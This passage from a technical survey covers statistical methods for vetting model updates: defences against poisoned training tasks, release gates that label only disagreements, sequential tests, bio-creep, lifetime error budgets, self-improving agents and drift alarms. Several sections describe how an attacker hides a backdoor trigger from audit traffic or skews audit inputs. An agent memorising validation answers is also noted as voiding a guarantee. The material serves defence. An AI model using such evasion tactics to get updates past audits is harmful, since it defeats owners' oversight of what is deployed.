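Task-to-task verification is for attackers who poison a fixed number $K$ of tasks, however severely. A large jump in the parameters might mean that the newest task is poisoned, or that a clean task has corrected earlier damage. Hu and Duan resolve this by combining the last two updates so that the influence of all older history cancels. If the resulting score exceeds a threshold, the system discards both updates and returns to the parameters from before them. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to

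$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted probability of rejecting a clean task. Doubling the number of tasks halves the bound, while doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples it.

The proof assumes a linear model, one set of true parameters shared by all tasks, and an attacker who changes only labels. It also assumes that the noise has mean zero and a known variance, and that enough tasks carry information about every parameter. A genuine change in the world violates the assumption of shared parameters, and the detector might then discard the updates the owner needs.

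The robust feature defence allows the attacker to poison every task, but only with changes whose mean is zero given everything the attacker knows. At each step, the defence finds the combinations of parameters that a limited amount of noise would disturb most and regularizes them more strongly. The regularization formula also requires that the tasks vary along the same set of directions. Hu and Duan prove the faster convergence only for a special case where the protected directions stay the same over time. The zero-mean condition is hard to justify in practice, since an attacker who can add noise to labels can usually add a constant shift too.

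Hu and Duan tested task-to-task verification by splitting CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into 100 tasks each and poisoning ten. The detector found every attack, including those on a nonlinear network that the theorem doesn't cover, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to its level in a run without attacks. However, the detector compared each score with the average of recent scores rather than with the threshold in the proof.

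They also tested iCaRL, a method that stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. It withstood the ten poisoned tasks better than ordinary regularization because the stored examples were clean. It did considerably worse under frequent attacks designed to disturb its most sensitive features.

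## Testing one model update before release

An update can make a model worse even if nobody has poisoned its training data. The owner can release the new version only if a statistical test on labelled examples shows, with a chosen probability, that it meets a stated condition. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automates this test. The system calculates how many labelled examples the owner must supply, then passes or fails each submitted version.

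In one example, a new version must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one, and the system estimates the difference to within one point with probability 0.9999. The new version passes if its measured gain is above three points and fails if it is below one point. Between those values the result is inconclusive, and the owner decides in advance how to treat such cases. Counting them as failures prevents false passes but rejects most versions whose true gain is 2.5 points.

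### How many labels the condition needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. If each measurement lies in a range of width $r$, the average exceeds the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/r^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$n=\frac{r^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

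For one model's accuracy, each example scores 0 or 1, so $r=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the owner needs 46,052 labels. For the difference between two models, each example scores −1, 0 or 1, so $r=2$ and the owner needs 184,207 labels, which take about 102 hours at two seconds each.

Much smaller test sets let many bad updates through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated release decisions based on 20 to 200 test cases. A simple gate, which allowed the new version to score slightly below the old one, released 29% to 42% of the versions that were truly worse. A gate that accounted for statistical uncertainty still released 22% to 35%.

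### Reusing the test set

Developers usually submit more than one version. If 32 versions share a test set and the developer isn't told the results, allowing each test an error probability of $\delta/32$ keeps the probability of any error at or below $\delta$, by a union bound. This argument no longer holds if the developer is told the results, because they can keep changes that happened to pass and drop those that failed, which makes later versions depend on the test data.

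Renggli and colleagues handle this by counting every version the developer might submit. The first version is fixed, the second depends on one pass-or-fail result, and the third depends on two. If the developer's choices depend on nothing else in the test data, 32 rounds allow fewer than $2^{32}$ possible versions, or about 4.3 billion. A union bound over all of them is valid whatever strategy the developer uses.

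| Use of the test set | Versions in the union bound | Labels for one accuracy | Labels for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | 46,052 | 184,207 |
| 32 versions, results withheld | 32 | 63,381 | 253,522 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail reported | $2^{32}$ | 156,956 | 627,821 |

The number of labels required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible versions, so each extra round adds about 3,500 labels for a single accuracy. This count assumes that the developer learns one bit per round. If the system reported accuracy to three decimal places, the same argument would require more than 1.1 million labels. If the developer obtained the test examples, they could fit the model to them, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

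The owner can avoid most of the extra labelling by retiring the test set as soon as a version passes. While the set is in use, every earlier result was therefore a failure, so each round has only one possible history and the middle row of the table applies. *AgentDevel* (2026), a release process for AI agents, takes a simpler approach. It tests every candidate on the same development examples and reserves a separate set for one final evaluation, so only the final figure is unaffected by reuse.

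### Labels where the versions disagree

An example on which both versions give the same answer can't show which one is better. *TestPrism* (2026) used this fact to decide whether to release a revised strategy for a language model. On 100 tasks, the old and revised strategies both succeeded on 46 and both failed on 40. The calculation uses only the other 14 tasks. Only the revised strategy succeeded on 12 of these, and only the old one on two. If the strategies were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning each of the 14, and the revised one would win 12 or more with probability $106/16{,}384$, or about 0.65%.

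Renggli and colleagues reduce labelling by using the disagreements between two versions of a model. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of inputs, the difference between their scores on each input is usually zero, so its variance is small. Bennett's inequality, which takes variance into account, requires about 21,900 examples instead of 184,207. The owner can find the disagreements without labels and needs to label only those, about 2,190 examples.

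This figure covers a single test. For 32 rounds with reported results, the paper's formula requires about 67,700 examples and up to 6,770 labels for each version. The calculation also assumes that the population doesn't change, so the paper recommends collecting all the unlabelled examples at the start.

They tried the system on eight models submitted in turn to a competition for recognising emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labels to compare the accuracy of successive versions to within two percentage points. Because successive versions disagreed on at most 10% of inputs, the 5,509 available labels were enough. The system kept the seventh model rather than the eighth, in line with the test accuracies.

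### Looking before the test is over

Repeated use is also a problem when the owner tests a single version on live traffic. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. But an engineer watching a release wants to check constantly and stop as soon as something looks wrong, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm from random variation.

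In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured this effect at Netflix. They simulated 100 releases that changed nothing and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 from each version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations, while a test based on a confidence sequence raised none.

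For a quantity $\theta$, a confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$ with

$$\Pr\big[\theta\in C_t\text{ for every }t\ge1\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only at one sample size $t$ chosen in advance. The simplest confidence sequence divides the error probability $\delta$ among the looks at the data, giving $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ to the look after $t$ observations, so that the total over infinitely many looks is $\delta$. With Hoeffding's inequality, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 observations, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single look planned in advance.

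Betting gives narrower intervals. For each candidate value $m$, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the observations at odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true mean. If $m$ is the true mean, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ dollars is at most $\delta$ (Ville's inequality). One can therefore reject $m$ at the 5% level if the wealth reaches 20 dollars, and the values not yet rejected form the confidence sequence. The gambler can bet more aggressively when the observations vary little, which helps when most score differences are zero.

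The same approach works for response time. Lindon and colleagues compared how long videos took to start under the old and new software. They tested the whole distribution because a release can leave the mean unchanged while making long delays more common. In one case, the test detected a slowdown after about 65 seconds, whereas the company's earlier method would have needed at least half an hour. By 100 seconds, the confidence sequence put the rise in the 75th percentile between 51 and 635 milliseconds.

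### Certifying an update without labels

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, combined confidence sequences with labelling only disagreements. The resulting procedure, DISCERN, compares the old model $f$ with the new model $g$ using a loss $\ell$ between 0 and $B$:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\ell(g(X),Y)-\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad \rho=\Pr\big[f(X)\ne g(X)\big].$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the new model is worse. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, $\Delta$ is the drop in accuracy and $B=1$. Here $\rho$ is the disagreement rate on live traffic. When the models agree, they have the same loss whatever the true answer is. When they disagree, their losses differ by at most $B$. Therefore

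$$|\Delta|\le B\rho.$$

The inequality is old, but Balachandran uses it to build an audit that can stop at any time. The audit ends with a verdict of "safe", meaning $\Delta<\varepsilon$, or "regression", meaning $\Delta>0$. The probability of a false verdict is at most $\delta$. If accuracy has fallen by half a point and $\varepsilon$ is one point, both verdicts are true and the audit may end with either.

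This guarantee applies to the specific pair of models being audited. The error bound in *BRIDGE* (2026), another method for deciding whether to accept an update, applies to the method's acceptance procedure across a population of tasks rather than to one deployed model.

In DISCERN's first tier, both models process the same unlabelled traffic, and a confidence sequence tracks their disagreement rate $\rho$. The update is safe once the sequence's upper limit falls below $\varepsilon/B$. If the models never disagreed, a single check of 299 inputs would establish $\rho<1\%$ with 95% confidence, but continuous monitoring would need more inputs.

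If the models disagree too often for this, the labelled tier estimates $\Delta$ directly. It requests a label for each disagreement with probability $\pi$, and gives each labelled disagreement a weight of $1/\pi$ to make up for those it skipped. With $\pi=1/4$, a labelled new error counts as +4, a labelled corrected error as −4, and everything else as 0. The average over all traffic is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, and a second confidence sequence determines when to stop.

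Another model may choose $\pi$ for each input, for example to label suspicious disagreements more often. As long as $\pi$ stays above a fixed minimum and doesn't depend on the true answer, bad choices of $\pi$ only waste labels, and the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls that model.

### The minimum number of labels

Suppose the models disagree on a fraction $\rho = 10\%$ of inputs and the owner wants to rule out an accuracy drop of $\varepsilon = 1$ percentage point. If exactly one model is right in each disagreement, the new model is wrong in 50% of disagreements when the two are equally accurate and in 55% when its accuracy is one point lower. Distinguishing these two rates takes on the order of $(\rho/\varepsilon)^2 = 100$ disagreements, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence.

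Balachandran turns this into a lower bound for every possible audit. For $B=1$ and $\rho$ between $2\varepsilon$ and $1/2$, certifying an equally good model can require an average of at least

$$\frac{\rho^2}{4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

labels. DISCERN needs at most about $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2+\rho/\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the two bounds match in that sense. An auditor who labels random traffic without comparing the models' answers finds a disagreement only once in every $1/\rho$ labels, and the lower bound rises by that factor. At $\rho=10\%$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, the minimum is 53 labels with the comparison and 530 without it.

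Constant factors affect how many labels are needed in practice. In the experiments at $\varepsilon=1\%$, the number of labels grew in proportion to $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$, by about 200 for each percentage point of disagreement. That trend gives about 2,000 labels at 10% disagreement, nearly 40 times the theoretical minimum.

### Replaying 785 updates

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models whose true difference was known from labelled data. In 715 pairs, the update changed only the final layer of a classifier for text, documents or images. The other 70 pairs were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

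In the main experiment, the confidence sequence excluded the true $\Delta$ in one of 4,290 replayed streams, a miscoverage rate of 0.02% against a permitted 5%. Accuracy had fallen by at least two points in 660 streams, and 651 of these triggered an alarm within 5,000 inputs, a power of 98.6%. The median alarm came after 964 inputs. None of the 2,406 streams in which the new model was no worse triggered an alarm. On the language models, miscoverage was about 2% and power about 92%.

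At $\varepsilon=1\%$, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. In a separate comparison on 29 pairs, DISCERN needed a median of 70 labels, while a method that used the same judge model to choose which inputs to label, but could also choose inputs where the models agreed, needed about 1,950. Most of the reduction therefore comes from labelling only disagreements.

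The 56% figure depends heavily on the kind of update. Most of the harmless updates in the experiment changed a final layer so little that the typical disagreement rate was 0.3% or less, but some of the language-model pairs disagreed on 31% of inputs. An owner who retrains a whole network will probably need labels.

### Losses and labels that break the audit

The bound $|\Delta|\le B\rho$ requires a loss that depends only on the prediction and the true answer. It therefore does not cover the reliability of a model's confidence, which can differ between two classifiers that both answer "dog", one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. For losses that vary smoothly with the model's score, Balachandran replaces $\rho$ with the average change in score. The theory does not cover free-text answers whose quality a person or another model must judge.

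The audit doesn't cover response time either. Its label-free tier would approve a new version that gives exactly the same answers as the old one but takes ten times as long. Latency can be measured without labels, so the owner can time both versions on the same traffic and run a sequential test like Netflix's alongside the audit. The two tests must split the permitted error probability between them.

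The decision to label an input must not depend on which model is right. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 4% of inputs, exactly one is right each time, and the owner plans to label half of the disagreements and count each one twice. If user complaints lead the owner to label every new error but still count each one twice, the estimate will show a false drop in accuracy of two percentage points.

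False labels can also hide a regression. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of inputs, and the old model is right in 60 of every 100 disagreements and the new one in the other 40. Accuracy has then fallen by two points, but an attacker who falsifies ten of those 60 labels makes the models look equally accurate. Since DISCERN needs few labels, the owner can have several people check each one.

### An attacker in the audit traffic

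DISCERN tolerates an adversary who influences which disagreements get labels, but not one who chooses the inputs. Suppose the models disagree on 3% of honest users' inputs, and an attacker supplies three-quarters of the audit traffic, using only inputs on which the models agree. The measured disagreement rate falls to 0.75%, so the label-free tier can certify the update at $\varepsilon=1\%$. That verdict is correct for the audit traffic but may be wrong for honest users.

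An owner who can limit the attacker's share of traffic to $\lambda$ can correct for this. Honest users' disagreement rate is at most $\rho/(1-\lambda)$, so the label-free tier needs an upper limit below $(1-\lambda)\varepsilon/B$. The labelled tier is more fragile, because the attacker can submit inputs that only the new model gets right. With $B=1$, the true regression for honest users may be as large as

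$$\frac{\Delta+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

An attacker who controls even 1% of the traffic can therefore hide a one-point regression. The attacker can also block a useful update by submitting inputs on which the new model fails, or use up the labelling budget by submitting many inputs on which the old and new models disagree.

A hidden trigger is harder to deal with. An attacker who has poisoned the new model to fail only on pictures with a certain black square can keep the square out of the audit traffic. The two models may agree on every audit input, in which case the update passes without the owner labelling any of them. Correcting for the attacker's share of the traffic does not help, because the attacker sends nothing until after the release. The owner needs a separate defence against poisoning.

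Changing traffic can make the confidence sequence miss even without an attacker. When Balachandran made the population drift smoothly, the sequence missed the moving average of $\Delta$ in 6.4% of streams, and with sudden bursts it missed in 15.9%. A windowed variant restarts every 2,000 inputs and estimates $\Delta$ separately for each window. It missed in 0.01% of windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts.

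The 6.5% is a share of windows, whereas the 15.9% is a share of whole streams. Each stream had 20 windows, so the windowed variant still averaged more than one miss per stream under bursts. The variant doesn't certify future traffic, but it can help an operator notice that a released model has started to fail, for instance after an attacker begins using a trigger. This requires running the old model alongside the new one and labelling the inputs on which they disagree.

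### New errors behind an equal average

If two models disagree on 10% of inputs, the new model may be wrong on 5% that the old one got right and correct the old one's errors on another 5%, which leaves accuracy unchanged ($\Delta=0$). Researchers call the new errors negative flips. Users who relied on the old answers experience them as a fault, regardless of the change in average accuracy.

The label-free tier also limits negative flips, because each one is a disagreement and $\rho$ is below $\varepsilon/B$. The labelled tier doesn't limit them because it lets corrections offset new errors, but an owner can use the same labels to estimate negative flips alone, with a separate confidence sequence and a share of $\delta$. DISCERN can also issue separate verdicts for groups of inputs that the owner names in advance.

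Negative flips are common in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates that raised the average accuracy of openly available models. One old model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. In each of five updates within the same model family, the old version had solved 43 to 125 problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of them.

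Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that a system could use to send risky requests back to the old model. No single sign worked best for all tasks and updates. Of three examples in which the old model handled 10% of requests, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because using the old model also brings back errors that the new one had corrected.

### Robustness lost in an update

A new model can also be vulnerable on inputs where the old one resisted attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers designed to resist small pixel changes. Even when the new model was more robust on average, attacks succeeded against it on roughly 2% to 6% of pictures where they had failed against the old one.

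Training that protects accuracy can make this much worse. Positive-congruent training penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on images that the old model classified correctly. Angioni and colleagues' alternative, RCAT, trains on attacked images. It keeps the new model close to the old model on images where the old model resisted the attack, and close to an already robust newer model on all of them. The table shows one update.

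| Model | Error | New errors | Error under attack | New errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15.48% | – | 44.05% | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.89% | 3.27% | 40.65% | 5.25% |
| New model, positive-congruent training | 5.35% | 1.12% | 84.05% | 40.35% |
| New model, RCAT | 11.81% | 2.27% | 40.45% | 4.85% |

A gate that measured only ordinary accuracy and negative flips would choose the model in the third row, which attacks defeat 84% of the time. RCAT avoids that loss of robustness, but over ten updates it reduced new errors under attack by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with installing the new model directly. Angioni and colleagues prove that training with such a constraint approaches the best model the constraint permits as data accumulate, but their proof doesn't limit the flips in any one update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving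 Training* (2025) also notes that when an update adds classes, preserving the old ones may leave the new ones poorly learned.

DISCERN's inequality can cover robustness if each model's output includes its label and whether that label has a certificate at a chosen radius. Certified accuracy depends only on this pair and the true label, so it can't fall by more than the share of inputs on which the two models' pairs differ. The audit must compute two certificates per input, which is slow with smoothing but practical with Lipschitz networks.

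## A long series of model updates

A release gate compares two versions of a model, but a system in service may go through dozens. Suppose the gate passes any update that loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, as DISCERN does at $\varepsilon=1\%$. Ten updates that each lose just under a point will all pass, and the system will end up almost ten points less accurate even though the gate judged every update correctly.

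Wrong verdicts add up too. If a developer submits twenty bad versions and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad one, on average one gets through. Lowering that 5% reduces false approvals but doesn't stop the gradual loss, because that loss comes from updates that were correctly approved. The owner could instead allow each of the ten updates to lose only 0.1 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many labels, so a comparison that needed 184,207 labels would need 18.4 million.

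### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual decline bio-creep. It occurs when researchers show that each new drug is not much worse than the last approved one, which was itself slightly worse than the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in diagnostic software, which companies can change much faster than drugs. It measures accuracy by sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable relative to an old one if it loses no more than a margin $\varepsilon$ on either measure and improves on at least one.

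A company can satisfy this rule and still make the software worse. With a margin of five points, it may give up 2.5 points of sensitivity to gain 1.25 points of specificity. The next update can do the reverse. After both updates, each measure is 1.25 points lower, and the company can repeat the two updates.

The maximum decline depends on which earlier version the test uses for comparison. If it uses the latest approved version, $k$ updates can lower a measure by up to $k\varepsilon$. If it uses the original version, no measure falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its starting value, but the software can lose everything it has gained since. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter policy, requiring each new version to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. When its tests are correct, each measure falls no more than $\varepsilon$ below its best earlier value.

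The simulations of the policies used a margin of five points. In the "trades" scenario, the developer kept submitting trades like the pair above. In the "rise and fall" scenario, the submitted versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The number of versions used includes the original.

| Comparison | Trades: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions used | Rise and fall: average sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
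|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 43.4 | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 3.7 | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 2.9 | 78.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version led to a seven-point loss in the first scenario. Comparing it with the original did badly in the second, because a version that beat the weak original could replace a much better one in use. The strict policy did well in both scenarios, but it can be slow to approve real improvements. When every submitted version was four points better than the current one on both measures, sensitivity over the run averaged 75.3% under the strict policy and 77.1% under comparison with the latest version.

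The strict policy also assumes that the ranking of versions stays roughly constant. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but better at certain moments. The policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without any updates.

### A lifetime error budget

Choosing the right comparison prevents creep, but each test can still pass a bad version by chance. An owner can limit this with a lifetime error budget $\alpha$, the permitted probability of ever approving a bad update. Equal shares won't work for an unlimited series of tests, since their sum eventually exceeds any budget. Alpha-spending releases the budget in shrinking parts instead. One schedule gives test $k$, counting from 0, the level

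$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}=\alpha\left(\frac1{k+1}-\frac1{k+2}\right).$$

The levels sum to at most $\alpha$, because all the fractions except the first cancel. By the union bound, the probability of any false approval is therefore at most $\alpha$, as long as each test's probability of a false approval stays within its level whatever the results of earlier tests.

For a budget of 5%, the table shows the levels and the number of labels needed, by Hoeffding's inequality, to compare two versions to within one percentage point.

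| Test | Level | Budget released so far | Labels for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.5% | 73,778 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 3.33% | 95,750 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.55% | 153,925 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 244,321 |

The tenth test's level is 55 times smaller than the first's, but the test needs only about twice as many labels, because the number of labels grows with $\ln(1/\alpha_k)$. An owner who can collect only 73,778 labels per test must accept a wider margin, of 1.4 points at the tenth test and 1.8 at the hundredth.

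With little data, the tests' significance levels can become so small that hardly any updates pass, a problem known as alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoid it by limiting bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds. Once a test leaves the window, its level returns to the budget. In their simulations, they allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals per window, which would permit about two over 150 rounds. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle updates in between.

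### Passing the budget on after an approval

An owner can also reuse the level of a test that approved its candidate. Suppose the first test gets the whole 5% budget, and each approval passes the full 5% on to the next test. Every test then runs at 5% until a candidate fails, after which no budget remains. The chance of ever approving a bad version is still at most 5%, because approving the good versions before the first bad one is not an error, the first bad version passes with probability at most 5%, and the series ends if it fails.

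*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a test set that the owner reuses. With pass-or-fail results, ten rounds allow 1,023 possible tests, so dividing a 5% budget equally would leave each with 0.005%. The paper's procedures reassign the share of each successful test to other tests and account for the tendency of successive versions to make similar errors. In the paper's experiments, the procedures approved substantially more good updates than equal shares did.

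Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a lifetime budget to replace the controller of a machine again and again. Their method, Dejavu, trains each candidate in a simulator and tests it on recordings of the current controller at work, before the candidate has controlled the real machine at all. If the candidate would choose a recorded series of actions twice as often as the current controller, that recording counts double. Dejavu installs the candidate once an upper confidence limit on its expected cost, such as time spent in a danger zone, is at or below a fixed limit $\ell$. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more recordings to pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee:

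$$\Pr\big[\text{some installed controller has expected cost above }\ell\big]\le\alpha_0+\alpha,$$

where $\alpha_0$ bounds the probability that the initial controller was already unsafe. Because $\ell$ never moves, creep cannot carry a correctly tested controller past it, although a series of updates can use up a comfortable safety margin.

Dejavu treats approvals and refusals differently:

- After an approval, the next test inherits the successful test's level and starts with new recordings, which must come from the newly installed controller.
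- After a refusal, that level is gone. The next candidate gets a smaller one from a reserve but can reuse the existing recordings, and Dejavu collects more only if the candidate doesn't pass on those.

With a 5% error budget, the tenth test has a significance level of about 2.8% if the previous nine updates were all approved, but 0.014% if they were all refused. Under the simple schedule, the level would be 0.045% in both cases.

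Reusing recordings is valid only if nobody trains or selects candidates using those recordings or the test results. This rules out a model trained on the same user traffic later used to test it, but a candidate trained entirely in a simulator can meet the condition.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on two simulated robots and a small grid world, using a second simulator in place of the real environment. Across 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted 10% failure probability and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. The third method, which learned directly in the second simulator, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. The proof assumes that the recordings are independent, that the environment never changes, and that the maximum weight on a recording is known. If the true weights exceed the assumed maximum, the estimated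 cost is too low and an unsafe controller may pass.

### Agents that propose their own updates

An AI agent can improve itself without retraining its language model by rewriting its instructions, memory, tools or workflow. Many such agents keep any change that scores higher on a validation set. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, replace this rule with a statistical gate called TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least $\varepsilon$, rather than the probability of ever accepting one:

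$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\text{accepted updates that lose at least }\varepsilon}{\max(1,\ \text{accepted updates})}\right]\le q.$$

If the agent has already accepted $R$ updates, one more bad update can add at most $1/(R+1)$ to the final share, and a test at level $\alpha_t$ accepts a bad update with probability at most $\alpha_t$. TRUST therefore subtracts $\alpha_t/(R+1)$ from the budget $q$ before each test and does not add it back, even if the test refuses the update. If $q=30\%$ is spread evenly over 30 rounds, each round uses one percentage point, so the first test runs at level 1% and a test after four acceptances runs at 5%.

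A language model adjusts these amounts, assigning more to updates that look promising. It does so before the agent runs the validation tasks, so poor choices can waste budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

Reused data are a bigger problem, because the agent sees its earlier validation results when it designs the next update. TRUST requires stronger evidence when it is likely to reuse tasks. At the main setting, the proof assumes that a version that truly loses ten points will appear to lose at least eight on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues leave open how to determine the right correction from data. An agent that memorised the validation answers would violate the assumption, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

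The tests of TRUST used two language models, two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the simple higher-score rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The final gains were much closer, at 23.6 and 24.8 points respectively. Two gates limited the probability of any false acceptance over the whole run; one accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all runs.

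The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The experiments used $q=30\%$ and $\varepsilon=10$ points, so up to 30% of accepted updates could lose ten points or more on average. Smaller losses don't count, and TRUST compares each candidate only with the latest accepted version, so three nine-point losses in a row could lower the score by 27 points without using any of the permitted 30%. This is bio-creep again, and ruling it out would require a comparison with earlier versions or a fixed minimum score.

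### Monitoring between updates

A model that deserved approval can become less accurate when its inputs change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm to detect this. Before release, the owner uses a labelled test set to compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate. After release, the owner uses a confidence sequence to compute a lower limit on the average error rate since release. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. If each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the owner checks after every label and the population keeps drifting.

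Suppose the model got 5% of 10,000 test examples wrong, which gives an upper limit of 6.4% on its error rate. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower limit in production passes 8.4%. A long record of good performance can delay the alarm. If the error rate jumps to 12% after 100,000 labelled inputs at 5%, the average error rate needs more than 90,000 further labels to reach 8.4%. The owner can react faster by starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of them does. The guarantee is then on the average time until a false alarm, rather than on the probability of ever having one.

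In medicine or lending, the true answer may arrive months after a model's prediction. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the main model makes large errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold for flagging inputs, then raise an alarm if the share of flagged inputs in production grows too large. In their experiments, the second model predicted errors poorly, but usually at most a quarter of the production inputs it flagged were false positives.

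The limit on false alarms holds only if flagged harmless inputs are, on average over time, no more common in production than in the original data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic settings. An attacker could cause a large violation by sending many harmless inputs that look risky, until the owner stops taking the alarm seriously. To avoid detection, the attacker would instead look for failures of the main model that the second model doesn't predict, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

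Labels don't remove this problem, because an attacker can keep a hidden trigger out of the labelled sample, just as in an audit before release. If all the labels come from one group of hospitals, an attacker can use the trigger only at other hospitals, and the measured error will stay at 5%. The owner can make this harder by waiting until inputs arrive and then choosing at random which ones to label. If each input has a 1% chance of being chosen, and the attacker can't predict the choice, the probability that 300 harmful inputs all escape labelling is about 5%.

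A few labelled failures may still not set off the alarm, because an attack on 1% of traffic raises the average error by at most one percentage point, which is within the two-point tolerance. The owner therefore also needs to investigate individual failures and monitor vulnerable groups of inputs separately.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act and European aviation guidance do not require a statistical guarantee over a series of updates. The FDA does let medical device manufacturers get a series of changes cleared in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews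 the plan together with the device. Changes covered by the plan then need no new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer could include a lifetime error budget in the validation methods, but the FDA does not list one among the plan's elements.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment don't count as one. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum error probability or confidence level. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases.

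European aviation guidance is more restrictive about learning in service. The March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models frozen at approval and excludes online learning. It comes closest to calling for a statistical guarantee, because one of its objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, but such a bound applies to one fixed model. The paper is preliminary, non-binding guidance, and for now it keeps machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions.

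In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act (EASA, 2026). A draft of the next concept paper followed in June 2026, and EASA accepted comments until August 12. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but a developer can complete that training before approval and freeze the resulting model.

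## Learned indexes and filters in a database

Aviation guidance can require a frozen model, but a database changes whenever its users write to it. A database finds records through an index, which maps a key, such as a customer number, to the record's location in storage. In a learned index, a machine-learning model predicts that location and a short search corrects the prediction, so a bad prediction delays the answer without making it wrong.

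### From prediction error to delay

Suppose a database stores its records in order of their keys. The traditional index, the B-tree, finds a record by comparing its key with others on the way down a balanced tree. For $n$ records this takes about $\log_2 n$ comparisons, or 27 for 100 million, whatever the keys are.

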